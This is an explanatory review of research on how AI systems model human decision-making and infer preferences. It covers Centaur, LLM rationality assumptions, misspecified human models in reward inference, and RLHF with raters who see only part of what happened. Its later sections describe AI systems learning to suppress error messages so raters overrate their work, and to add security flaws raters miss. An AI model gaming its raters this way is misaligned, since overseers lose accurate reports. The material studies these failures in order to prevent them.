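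*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur predicts remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns about it. The paper interprets Binz and colleagues as treating the reproduction of human behaviour as a sign that the model's workings are aligned with the mind's. That inference is weak, because the tiny networks could reproduce the choices of quite different simulated learners. Binz and colleagues do offer some evidence from inside the model by showing that Centaur's internal activity predicts people's brain activity better than Llama's does. But they also write that turning Centaur into a theory of cognition remains future work.

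In one example, Binz and colleagues used an opaque model, Centaur, to improve a simple rule. People chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated a rule in which people count the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability. This improved the score from 181.7 to 71.7, where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The final formula fits on one line, and its assumptions are easy to check. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025)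 automates a similar search by having a language model write short programs that researchers can read as hypotheses about how people choose.

### What language models assume about people

Most AI assistants are language models without Centaur's extra training, so their model of people is whatever they learned from text. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested that model of people on Peterson and colleagues' 9,831 problems by asking five language models what a person would choose.

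When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their predictions were close to a rule of always picking the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. GPT-4o's predictions still had a correlation of 0.61 with the real choices, but the models' predictions followed expected value far more consistently than people did. When the models answered without reasoning first, their predictions were no closer to people's choices or to the rule, and GPT-4-Turbo seemed at times to ignore the probabilities. In a side test, GPT-4o predicted the choices of monkeys instead, and these predictions were closer to what people do.

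"Rational" here means maximising expected value, so someone who consistently dislikes risk counts as irrational. This definition affects the title's claim about people, but not the finding that the models predicted their choices badly.

Liu and colleagues also tested how language models infer what people want from what they choose. The models read 47 descriptions of someone choosing between groups of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two others together is stronger evidence than choosing it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings and at 0.95 with those of a model that assumes noisily rational choice. So the language model made the same assumption about the chooser that people make, as expected from Baker and colleagues' experiments with moving dots.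 This makes the error hard to notice. A user who asks an assistant why a friend made some choice will probably find its answer sensible, because she assumes the same rationality.

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The more capable models in their tests mostly predicted more rational choices, but that trend may not have continued. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. These experiments measured the models' own choices, and a model can choose like a person without predicting people well, or the reverse. Only repeating Liu and colleagues' test on 2026 models would show whether those models still overestimate how rationally people choose.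 Centaur's results suggest the problem is fixable, since training Llama on people's real choices greatly improved its predictions.

### Few direct comparisons

These studies mostly compare bias models with learned ones. Few studies directly compare a bias model with a belief-and-constraint model on the same human data. BEAST's comparison with prospect theory comes close, but BEAST combines limited thinking with biased sampling. Jacob and colleagues' thinking-budget model is clearly a belief-and-constraint model, but they mainly compared it with noise models and an earlier model of search, neither of which represents a named bias. Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment showed that using an estimate of people's internal model can improve their play, but it didn't test whether a bias formula would have done as well.

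The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. When a gamble's odds are stated, people have little to be wrong about except whether to trust those odds. Bias formulas for risk were developed from experiments of this kind, so large collections of gambles test them where they should predict best. A fairer comparison would also include tasks in which people have to learn how something works, such as an unfamiliar machine.

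### Situations unlike the training data

Dragan argues that assuming people have goals helps an AI predict them in new situations. Suppose the motorway driver has taken the motorway on 82 of the last 100 evenings, all of them with the road open. A model that has learned only this habit would still predict an 82% chance that she takes it after she hears about an accident. A model that assumes she wants to get home, with the noise level from the first example, lowers its prediction from 82% to 8%. It needs no data on how she responds to closures, because it recalculates which road serves her goal.

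In the same example, if the accident has happened but she hasn't heard about it, the habit model predicts her choice correctly and the goal model gets it badly wrong, unless the goal model also represents what she knows. Knowing her goals helps the AI predict her choices in a new situation only if it also has a reasonable idea of what she believes about that situation.

The evidence on whether structured models transfer better is mixed. In simulations, Reddy and colleagues used internal models learned on some goals to interpret behaviour directed at other goals, which is the kind of transfer Dragan has in mind. Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB generalises well across experimental contexts. But in Binz and colleagues' three-option task, the psychological model did worst. Its parameters came from a similar task with two options, and its score of 0.98 was only a little better than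 the 1.10 from random guessing. Centaur scored 0.42, despite having no explicit goals or beliefs built in.

Centaur's success is a serious counterexample to the idea that a model needs a hand-written theory of mind to transfer well. That success may depend heavily on the breadth of Llama's training data, since a smaller version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama generalised less robustly. Centaur was also tested only on psychology experiments described in words. Dragan's argument is strongest when the person and her goal stay the same and one fact about the world changes, as when a driver hears about an accident, and none of the tests resembles that case.

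### What accuracy leaves open

The model that predicts choices best can be less useful than a worse predictor to an AI trying to learn what someone wants. The most restricted of Peterson and colleagues' networks gives every payoff a value, which an AI could at least treat as a guess at the person's reward function. The unrestricted network takes in both gambles together and returns only the chance that people choose the first, so it gives neither gamble a value of its own.

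Peterson and colleagues' mixture model recovers almost all of that accuracy and is readable again, but it has two value functions, one of which shows clear loss aversion. Which function it relies on depends mainly on the largest and smallest payoffs and how spread out the payoffs are. If a person turns down a gamble under the loss-averse function that she would have accepted under the other, the model can predict her refusal without indicating which function represents what she wants, which an assistant investing her savings would have to decide.

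Most of these choices also involve only one step, in which a person picks a gamble, perhaps sees the result, and moves on to the next. A model could predict every choice in Peterson and colleagues' collection without having to represent a plan. But many of the errors that matter to an assistant only appear over several steps, like buying a gym membership and then not going, or steering a boat towards a dock while misjudging how far it will drift.

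## How much does a wrong model of the person distort what the AI learns?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use the example of a graduate student to show how much an AI's conclusions about a person depend on its model of her. The student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but she loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. She has made a common error called the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a task will take. If an AI attributes her lateness to noise, it can't tell whether she wanted to finish earlier or later than she did. If it models her as a hyperbolic discounter, it may conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

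Steinhardt and Evans warned in a 2017 essay on misspecification that an AI with the wrong bias in its model of humans can do arbitrarily badly. Later work has tried to find out how much harm a wrong model usually does, and whether a nearly right one is good enough.

### Worse than not watching

Reward inference is hard to test on real people because nobody knows their true reward functions. Inferring them from what people do or say requires assuming a model of human behaviour, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Chan and colleagues therefore used simulated people, each with a known reward function and one bias, which they produced by altering the Bellman update.

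In Chan and colleagues' first experiment, simulated people moved between ten states, with two possible actions in each. Three of the states gave rewards, and each reward could be one of four sizes, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The AI watched up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly to all 64, so its mistakes couldn't come from approximation. The researchers repeated this in 20 randomly generated environments and scored the AI by the probability it gave to the true reward function.

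When the AI assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, its score fell sharply. The choice of human model mattered much more than which bias the person had. In some cases the AI would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial guess. Similarly, when the AI wrongly assumed that the motorway driver knew of the closure, its confidence that she just wanted to get home fell from 90% to 52% after one observation.

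Short-sighted planning causes a similar error. In a small icy maze, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the nearer of two rewards because she hasn't considered the other. A noisily rational person would go there only if the nearer reward were almost as good as the farther one. An AI that assumes she is noisily rational will conclude that the farther reward isn't worth much to her.

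An approximate model of the bias often helped a great deal. When the AI knew which bias a person had but not how strong it was, it still did better in many cases than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, treating someone who plans only a few steps ahead as someone who steeply discounts future rewards.

But the people in these tests were all simulated, each with a single bias in a form the researchers had written. A real person has several biases at once, and the AI's designer may not have thought of all of them. So although the tests show that a half-right model can be much better than none, they don't show that correcting for one of a real person's biases while ignoring the rest would help as much.

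### When a bias gives more away

Chan and colleagues found that an AI can learn more from some biased people than from a perfectly rational person, provided it has the right model of them. Their clearest example is a simulated driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling. The AI has to work out which of four possible weights she puts on keeping up her speed.

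A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four weights, so watching her reveals almost nothing about how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares enough, she tries to overtake the front car by going off the road.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the AI gives the true weight | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 is a perfect match) | Score when driving by the inferred rewards (1 is the best possible) |
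|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The AI would get 25% by guessing among the four candidates. The last two columns come from a second method that looks for one best reward function instead of comparing the four. For the seven-step driver, the AI learned a reward function that was badly wrong but still drove fairly well. Merging was a good idea under most of the reward functions it might have learned, so the error would do more harm on another road.

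Short-sighted driving isn't worth copying, even though it makes the driver easier to understand. The AI benefits from it only because it knows exactly how far ahead the driver plans.

Noise can help for the same reason. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between an option worth θ points and one worth nothing. If she is perfectly rational, she always takes the first, whether θ is 1 or 3. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she takes it 73% of the time when θ is 1 and 95% of the time when θ is 3, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how strong her preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks rational behaviour reveals nothing about a person's reward function, while noisily rational behaviour identifies it completely.

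In the random environments, at some strength, every bias Chan and colleagues tried except the one modelled on prospect theory let the AI learn more than it did from a rational person, and optimism helped most. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would require people to be short-sighted in a way that the robot could model precisely, and they haven't tested it on anyone.

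### Do small errors stay small?

Models of people will never be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a very wrong one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that both can happen.

The discouraging result applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose a thermostat accepts any setting between 16 and 24 degrees, and the AI sees someone choose 22.374 and concludes that she likes a warm room. But suppose people who like the cold have a quirk that the AI's model leaves out, which makes them a billion times more likely than the AI assumes to choose a setting extremely close to 22.374. That range is so narrow that they still hardly ever choose a setting in it, so the AI's model of them is almost perfect. It is wrong only about the one choice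 the AI has seen, which was probably made by someone who likes the cold.

Hong and colleagues prove that, for any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the AI's model in every state, but for whom the AI's squared error in what it learns is still more than half of the largest possible error. They point out that this is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk would have to be designed around the specific actions the AI saw.

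The encouraging result is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the person's real choices, averaged over the situations she gets into. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires a graph of the logarithm of an action's probability against how much the person values something to bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. For example, an action that becomes less likely as she values chocolate more can't become more likely again as she values it more still. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases satisfy this condition, though they also give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

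If the condition holds, a better human model lowers the upper bound on the error. The formula bounds the squared error, so halving the bound on the error itself requires reducing the divergence to a quarter.

The ceiling can be very high, however. For a person with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max / (1 − γ)² · (error in her beliefs)

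where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, this multiplies the error in her beliefs by 80,000. The formula is therefore good evidence that improving a model is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that any particular model is good enough.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip in a maze, people who were short-sighted in their planning, and people who were still learning the game Lunar Lander. In every case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the reward the AI learned.

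They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. These players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players' pooled behaviour, and used the network to stand in for a human player. They then had the AI infer where the pad was using a series of human models, from a model of nearly perfect play to one that matched the network. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the human model got closer to the network.

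This is the best evidence so far that the result applies to real people, but the test was narrow. The AI had only one number to infer, and each model was a mixture of perfect play and the correct model, so every improvement brought it directly closer to the correct one. A designer who doesn't know the correct model can't arrange that. Adding loss aversion, for example, might make a model fit better in some situations and worse in others.

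### What the theorems allow

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in a human model are harmless when the AI has unlimited data. They compare three common models. No error is harmless if the model assumes perfect rationality. The noisily rational model is much more robust. With it, the AI learns a reward function with the right best plans as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and, in every situation, takes the best ones most often, whatever the pattern of their other choices.

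This explains why noisy rationality works well for occasional slips and badly for systematic biases. A bias that makes the wrong choice the most common one, even in a single situation, removes the guarantee. The stricter guarantee that the AI also ranks all the inferior plans correctly holds only if the noisily rational model has no error other than a wrong value of β.

None of the three models gives any guarantee if the AI has the wrong discount factor or dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor might not lead to a similar reward function, though they had presumed in 2022 that it would.

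Suppose a person prefers one option to another because it gives her 1 point of pleasure immediately. Her choice could also be explained by the option taking away 909 points now and giving her 1,000 points one step later. If the AI assumes her discount factor is 0.91, the option is worth 0.91 × 1,000 − 909 = 1 point under this second explanation too, so the AI can't tell the two explanations apart. If her real discount factor is 0.90, the second explanation makes the option worth −9 points to her. An AI that settled on that explanation would therefore have learned a reward function under which she should avoid the option she prefers. If the option instead took away 9,099 points and gave her 10,000, the AI would still value it at 1 point, but at her real discount factor it would be worth −99. With large enough sums, any error in the discount factor, however small, can cause this problem.

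Wrong probabilities cause the same problem. Winning 1,000 points and losing 1,000 points cancel out at even odds, but not if one of them has a 51% chance.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to a distance of at least 0.5 between the learned reward function and the true one. If the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions, however slightly, no upper bound below 1 can be guaranteed for this distance.

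Some of the cases behind that last result are mild. With β = 1, someone who likes tea more than coffee by 0.01 points chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in predicting choices is enough to confuse the two. The scale ignores how strong a preference is, so this mistake counts as the worst possible error even though the person would hardly notice it.

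These are also worst-case theorems, so one bad pair of reward functions rules out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate accept that an AI might avoid the problem by excluding strange reward functions from the start, if it can be sure that the true one isn't among them. For example, someone who knows that nobody loses 909 points by having a drink can dismiss the second explanation above.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and for measuring error by how far the learned number is from the true one. On that measure, the tea drinker and the coffee drinker are almost identical, although they want opposite things. Both criticisms are fair, but the two sets of results don't contradict each other. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the AI already knew the form of the reward function and had to find one number, whereas Skalse and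 Abate let the reward function take any form. A wrong model of the person is therefore most dangerous when the AI knows least about what people might want.

For belief-and-constraint models, the important theorem is the one about dynamics. Even if an AI has worked out a player's beliefs about a lander's engine to within 1%, her behaviour could still lead it to the wrong reward function, unless it also has reason to think her goals are fairly ordinary.

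### Learning the planner from data

If every formula for human error is wrong somewhere, an AI might do better to learn how people plan by watching them. Shah and colleagues tested this idea in simulation. They couldn't learn the planner without assumptions, because any behaviour would then fit any reward function. So they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the AI knows what she wants in some of the tasks or she is close to rational.

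The planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate the Bellman update. When some rewards are known, the computer first trains the network to predict the person's behaviour from them. It then holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards in a new task until the network's output matches what she does there. When no rewards are known, the computer first trains the network to plan like a rational agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

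The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares with rewards or penalties. The simulated people were one rational planner and five biased ones, plus a noisy version of each. The biased ones were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one who overestimated how reliable their moves were, and one who underestimated it. The AI saw 8,000 examples of behaviour, and in the first method it knew the rewards in 7,000 of them.

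The figures below are averages of the results that Shah and colleagues give for each type of person. Each is the share of the best possible reward that an agent would earn by planning perfectly with the rewards the AI had inferred.

| The AI's human model | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan rationally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 75% | 85% |
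| Network learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner with no bias | 96% | 48% |

Among the networks, learning the planner was at least as good as assuming one. But when people's behaviour had no noise, an exact planner that ignored their biases beat every network, even though five of the six people were biased. When the person was fully rational, the exact planner earned 98.1% and the network that learned the planner with known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from a neural network's approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The network has to learn how to plan from examples, and any planning mistake becomes a mistake about what the person wants.

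This conclusion is less general than it sounds, because the second column shows that the learned planner did far better than the exact one with noisy people, and real people are noisy. But Shah and colleagues report results for only one exact planner, and another exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have done well in both columns.

A more worrying result is in their appendix, where they trained the planner and rewards together without first teaching the network to plan rationally. When the person being watched was the rational planner, this version predicted her moves in new grids better than any other method, at 72%, but earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. The exact planner predicted 26% of her moves and earned 98.1%. The best predictor learned almost nothing about what she wanted because it lacked the assumption that she was roughly rational. Moves are hard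 to predict when several are equally good, as they often are, but that doesn't explain this failure.

Better predictors of human choice, such as Centaur, don't remove this difficulty. Some later methods avoid the neural planner. Tian and colleagues did this by keeping the dynamics simple, and *Supervised Reward Inference* does it by learning rewards directly from labelled examples. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes another approach, by Viano and colleagues (2021), which is meant to make the inference more robust when the AI's model of the dynamics is wrong. Each of these methods replaces an assumption about people with one about the task or the data.

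### Noticing that no explanation fits

An AI with a wrong model of a person does less harm if it can detect that the model is wrong. One sign is that the person's behaviour looks unlikely under every explanation the AI has. In the noisy choice rule, β normally describes how reliably a person picks better actions. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, a 2018 paper by Fisac and colleagues, treats β as the robot's confidence in its own predictions.

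The 2018 paper has a robot estimate β while it watches someone walk. If she moves as predicted, β rises and the robot predicts her path more narrowly. If she keeps doing unexpected things, β falls, the predictions spread out, and the robot gives her more room. When the robot's model fitted the person well, estimating β worked about as well as using a fixed value. When she was avoiding an obstacle or heading for a goal that the model didn't include, the robot moved more safely and efficiently than it did with a fixed β. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses a similar method with a low and a high value of β, and updates their probabilities after each action.

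Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply the idea to what the person wants. In their example, a robot arm is carrying a cup and someone pushes it down because she wants it closer to the table. The robot has never considered that people might care about the distance to the table. It updates its beliefs about her goal θ and about β together:

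P(θ, β | push) ∝ P(push | θ, β) · P(θ, β)

Suppose the robot considers only two goals, keeping the cup to the left and keeping it to the right. The person can push left, right or down. If she wants the cup on the left, pushing left is best, pushing down is 1 point worse and pushing right is 2 points worse. If she wants it on the right, pushing right is best and the other two pushes are each 2 points worse. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the two goals. The person then pushes down.

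| How the robot treats β | Probability that she wants the cup on the left | Probability that β is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3 | 95% | — |
| Either 0 or 3, equally likely at first | 53% | 93% |

With a fixed β, the robot becomes almost certain that the person has a goal she doesn't have, because pushing down is a slightly less bad way to go left than to go right. If the robot also estimates β, it finds that neither goal explains the push, and its estimate of her goal barely changes. It can then carry on as before or ask her what she wants.

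The robot can't tell from a low β what is missing. The person may have a goal the robot hasn't considered, a mistaken belief, a bias, or a habit of pushing carelessly. And β stays high if a wrong explanation happens to fit, such as the driver's supposed love of motorways. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that it gets worse as the robot considers more possible goals, since a wrong one is then more likely to fit any single push. They propose getting more varied input from the person, because a wrong goal that explains one push probably won't explain them all.

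### How the failures differ

If an AI's model of a person leaves out their errors, the AI will mistake those errors for preferences. A driver who takes the motorway because he hasn't heard about an accident there will seem to love motorways, and a short-sighted planner in a maze will seem not to want the farther reward. If the AI models the wrong bias, it tends to mistake a preference for an error. For example, if it assumes that a saver is loss-averse when she can't afford to lose the money, it will correct for her caution and recommend a risk she was right to refuse. It will repeat the mistake in every decision where it applies the same bias model.

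When a belief-and-constraint model attributes the wrong belief to a person, it does harm mainly where that belief matters. An AI that wrongly thinks a driver hasn't heard about an accident will tell her about it needlessly, but it can still be right about what she wants for lunch. The harm is greater if the AI acts on the wrong belief without telling her, as when an assistant changes a pilot's commands even though she already knows how her craft works.

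Some kinds of model also make it easier for the AI to notice that they are wrong. A bias formula with one parameter can fit only a limited range of behaviour, so if it is wrong, some of the person's choices will probably look unlikely and the estimate of β will fall. If the model allows almost any belief, the AI will nearly always find one that fits the person's choices, and β will stay high. The AI then has to check the belief in another way. For example, if it thinks the graduate student underestimates how long papers take, it can ask her at the start of the next one when she expects to finish, and compare her answer with the actual date.

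## Does the approach help when AI is trained on human ratings?

The graduate student was acting on her own behalf, but companies also train language models on people's judgements of what an AI has done. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two of the model's outputs and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score G that makes the raters' choices probable:

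P(rater prefers output 1 to output 2) = σ( β · [ G(1) − G(2) ] ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Further training then pushes the language model towards outputs that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The formula applies noisy rationality to a choice between two options. It also assumes that the rater knows what the AI did, because G is the value of what really happened. A rater who sees only part of it has to guess the rest, and she chooses by comparing her guesses.

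### A rater who can't see the failures

Suppose an AI installs software and succeeds half the time. A failure produces an error message unless the AI suppresses it. The rater reads the log and scores each attempt with her estimate of the probability that it worked. She gives 0 if she sees an error and 0.9 if she doesn't.

When the AI lets errors show, half its attempts get 0.9 and half get 0, for an average of 0.45. When it suppresses them, every attempt gets 0.9. The software works half the time in both cases, but training on these marks will teach the AI to suppress errors. Collecting more marks won't help, because the rater will make the same guess each time.

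An AI that knows what the rater believes can correct for it. Let s be the value she places on a success and f the value she places on a failure. She gives a rating of 0 when she knows the attempt failed, so f = 0. She gives 0.9 when she thinks success is 90% likely, so 0.9s + 0.1f = 0.9, and s = 1. The AI can then apply these values to the actual outcomes. Half its attempts succeed whether or not it suppresses errors, so both policies are worth an average of 0.5 per attempt, and the AI gains nothing by suppressing errors.

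The trouble comes more from her mistaken belief than from the missing information. If she knew that the AI hides every error and fails half the time, she would give each clean log 0.5, which is right on average. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that any rater who knows exactly how the AI behaves and reasons perfectly would give feedback that is right on average, even if she saw nothing at all. They call this case unrealistic, since raters don't know the AI's policy.

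### Two ways to look better than the best policy

Lang and colleagues compare the true value of each course of events with the value the rater would expect from what she sees. Her overestimation error is the amount by which she values it too highly, and her underestimation error is the amount by which she values it too little. Averaged over everything an AI does,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

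In the example, suppressing errors gives 0.5 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.9. The 0.45 comes from failures she takes for likely successes, and the 0.05 from real successes she marks at 0.9 instead of 1. Showing errors gives 0.5 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.45.

They define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes the rater overestimate its work more, and so looks better. In overjustification, it makes her underestimate its work less, but does worse work. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but uses the whole hour to show how much work there was.

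Their main theorem covers cases where what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened. If standard RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above. The suboptimal policy looks better but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger than the optimal policy's, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The theorem doesn't require the AI to intend to deceive anyone, and it also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

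Because the theorem follows so closely from the definitions, it can't show how often these failures happen or how bad they are. The paper's worked examples are more informative about what causes them. In one, an AI has installed the software for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point, and can go on to install a second package called CUDA. A successful installation is worth another 10 points, a visible failure costs 5 and a hidden failure costs 6. Suppose CUDA installs half the time, and that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the AI stopped early or that it tried, failed and hid the error. Lang and colleagues' formulas then give these averages:

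| What the AI does next | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors will look best to the rater unless she is more than 83% sure that a log without any mention of CUDA conceals a failure. But too much suspicion can also make training reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the AI should stop, and the rater is 90% sure that such a log conceals a failure. Stopping looks worth −4.4 to her, because she suspects a hidden failure. Trying with errors shown is worth −2.5, and she can see that nothing is hidden, so it looks better than stopping. Training would therefore teach the AI to attempt an installation that will probably fail, which is overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below a third,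 no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right answer.

### What knowing the rater's beliefs can repair

Lang and colleagues then suppose that the AI knows exactly what the rater believes after seeing any log, and that it has unlimited comparisons from her. Let B(s | o) be the probability she assigns to a course of events s after seeing log o. Her choices determine the value of each course of events, except for a constant, which doesn't matter, and any extra term G′ for which

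Σ B(s | o) · G′(s) = 0 for every log o

The sum runs over all courses of events, and G′ must itself be a total of rewards for the states passed through. If the only such G′ is zero, the AI can learn what she wants. Otherwise it cannot learn some of her values, because she only rates an average of them.

The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI has switched error messages off. Suppose the rater thinks both cases are equally likely and values each at 10. If she instead valued a successful installation at 0 with error messages on and 20 with them off, the average would still be 10, so she would make the same choices. An AI that inferred those values would switch error messages off, even if it modelled her beliefs perfectly.

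In another example, the problem disappears. An AI has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a Python package. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails, so a log that doesn't mention it could mean that the AI succeeded or that it never tried. The AI can work out the value of stopping after Python from other logs that show the rater clearly what happened. It can then subtract this from the value she assigns to the unclear log to find the value of installing NumPy successfully without a log message.

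Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater, in two settings each. Standard RLHF failed to learn the best policy in any of the four. In the NumPy task, it learned to stop after Python when the rater was trusting, and to print a long log that she didn't want when she was suspicious. An AI that took her beliefs into account found the best policy in three settings. The theory predicts the two NumPy successes, but Lang and colleagues attribute the third, in a CUDA setting, to luck, because the rater's choices there still left her values unclear. The experiment checks the mathematics, since the AI received the rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, which nobody has for a real person.

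Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater's choices leave no ambiguity about her values, a small enough error in the AI's model of her beliefs causes only a small error in the values it learns. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results on wrong dynamics, but only because it assumes there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, modelling her beliefs can do harm. In one example from Lang and colleagues' paper, some of the values that fit the rater's feedback lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF would.

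### What the AI has to know about the rater

Real raters do misjudge what an AI has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. When the hand was only in front of the ball, they sometimes thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, language models misled people with limited time or skill into thinking the models' answers and programs were better than they were. These experiments are good evidence of the problem, but they don't show that modelling the raters' beliefs would solve it.

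Lang and Forré propose interpreting the rater's praise for the robot hand as praise for what she thought she saw. An AI that models her mistaken belief that the hand was holding the ball can learn from her praise that she wants the ball grasped.

To do this with the first paper's method, the AI would need a probability for every course of events that might lie behind everything the rater sees. People don't form such detailed beliefs, and nobody could write them all down. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security flaw:

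true value = Σ (how far each feature is present) · (how much she likes it)

rating = Σ (how far she believes each feature is present) · (how much she likes it)

The AI has to know which features matter to the person, how much of each is present in anything it might do, and how much of each she believes is present in whatever she sees. The only unknown is how much she likes each feature.

Suppose two programs both work and both contain the same security flaw. The rater notices the flaw in the first program and gives it 2 points, but misses it in the second and gives that one 10. If the AI knows what she noticed, it can infer that the flaw makes a program worth 8 points less, so the second program is also worth only 2. But if she never notices a flaw in any program, her ratings are consistent with any value for flaws, including a positive one. An AI that inferred a positive value would put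 security flaws in its programs.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the AI can learn the true value of everything it might do if each real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believes she has seen. She can therefore miss some faults, as long as she sometimes believes that each kind of fault is present. That belief can even be mistaken, provided the AI knows she holds it. But the AI can't learn how much she minds a fault she never recognises unless it already knows something else about her values. Such faults are likely to become more common as AI systems become more capable than the people rating them.

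The AI can also use a broader model than the true one, provided the broader model can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. If the ratings leave no ambiguity in the broader model, the AI gets the right answer. But a broader model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one. In one example, a hand moves around a small grid and presses a button, and the rater watches from below, so she can't tell some mirror-image positions apart. A model in which those positions could have different rewards left the AI unsure what she wanted. The ambiguity went away when the AI assumed that she doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored.

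For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model. One version of the model would receive only the information the rater had, and would have to interpret it as she does. A computer would find the weights that best predict her ratings from that version's activity, then apply them to the activity of a capable version that receives all the information. To make the first version match the rater's judgment, they suggest prompting the model to judge like a typical human evaluator, retraining it, or using a less capable copy from earlier in its training. If the rater lacks information but not skill, it may be enough to withhold the same information from the model.

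The researchers call this part of their proposal speculative and haven't tested it. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally. If the first version still recognises flaws that the rater missed, the computer will infer from her praise for those programs that she doesn't mind the flaws. An earlier copy of the model may also miss different flaws from the ones she misses.

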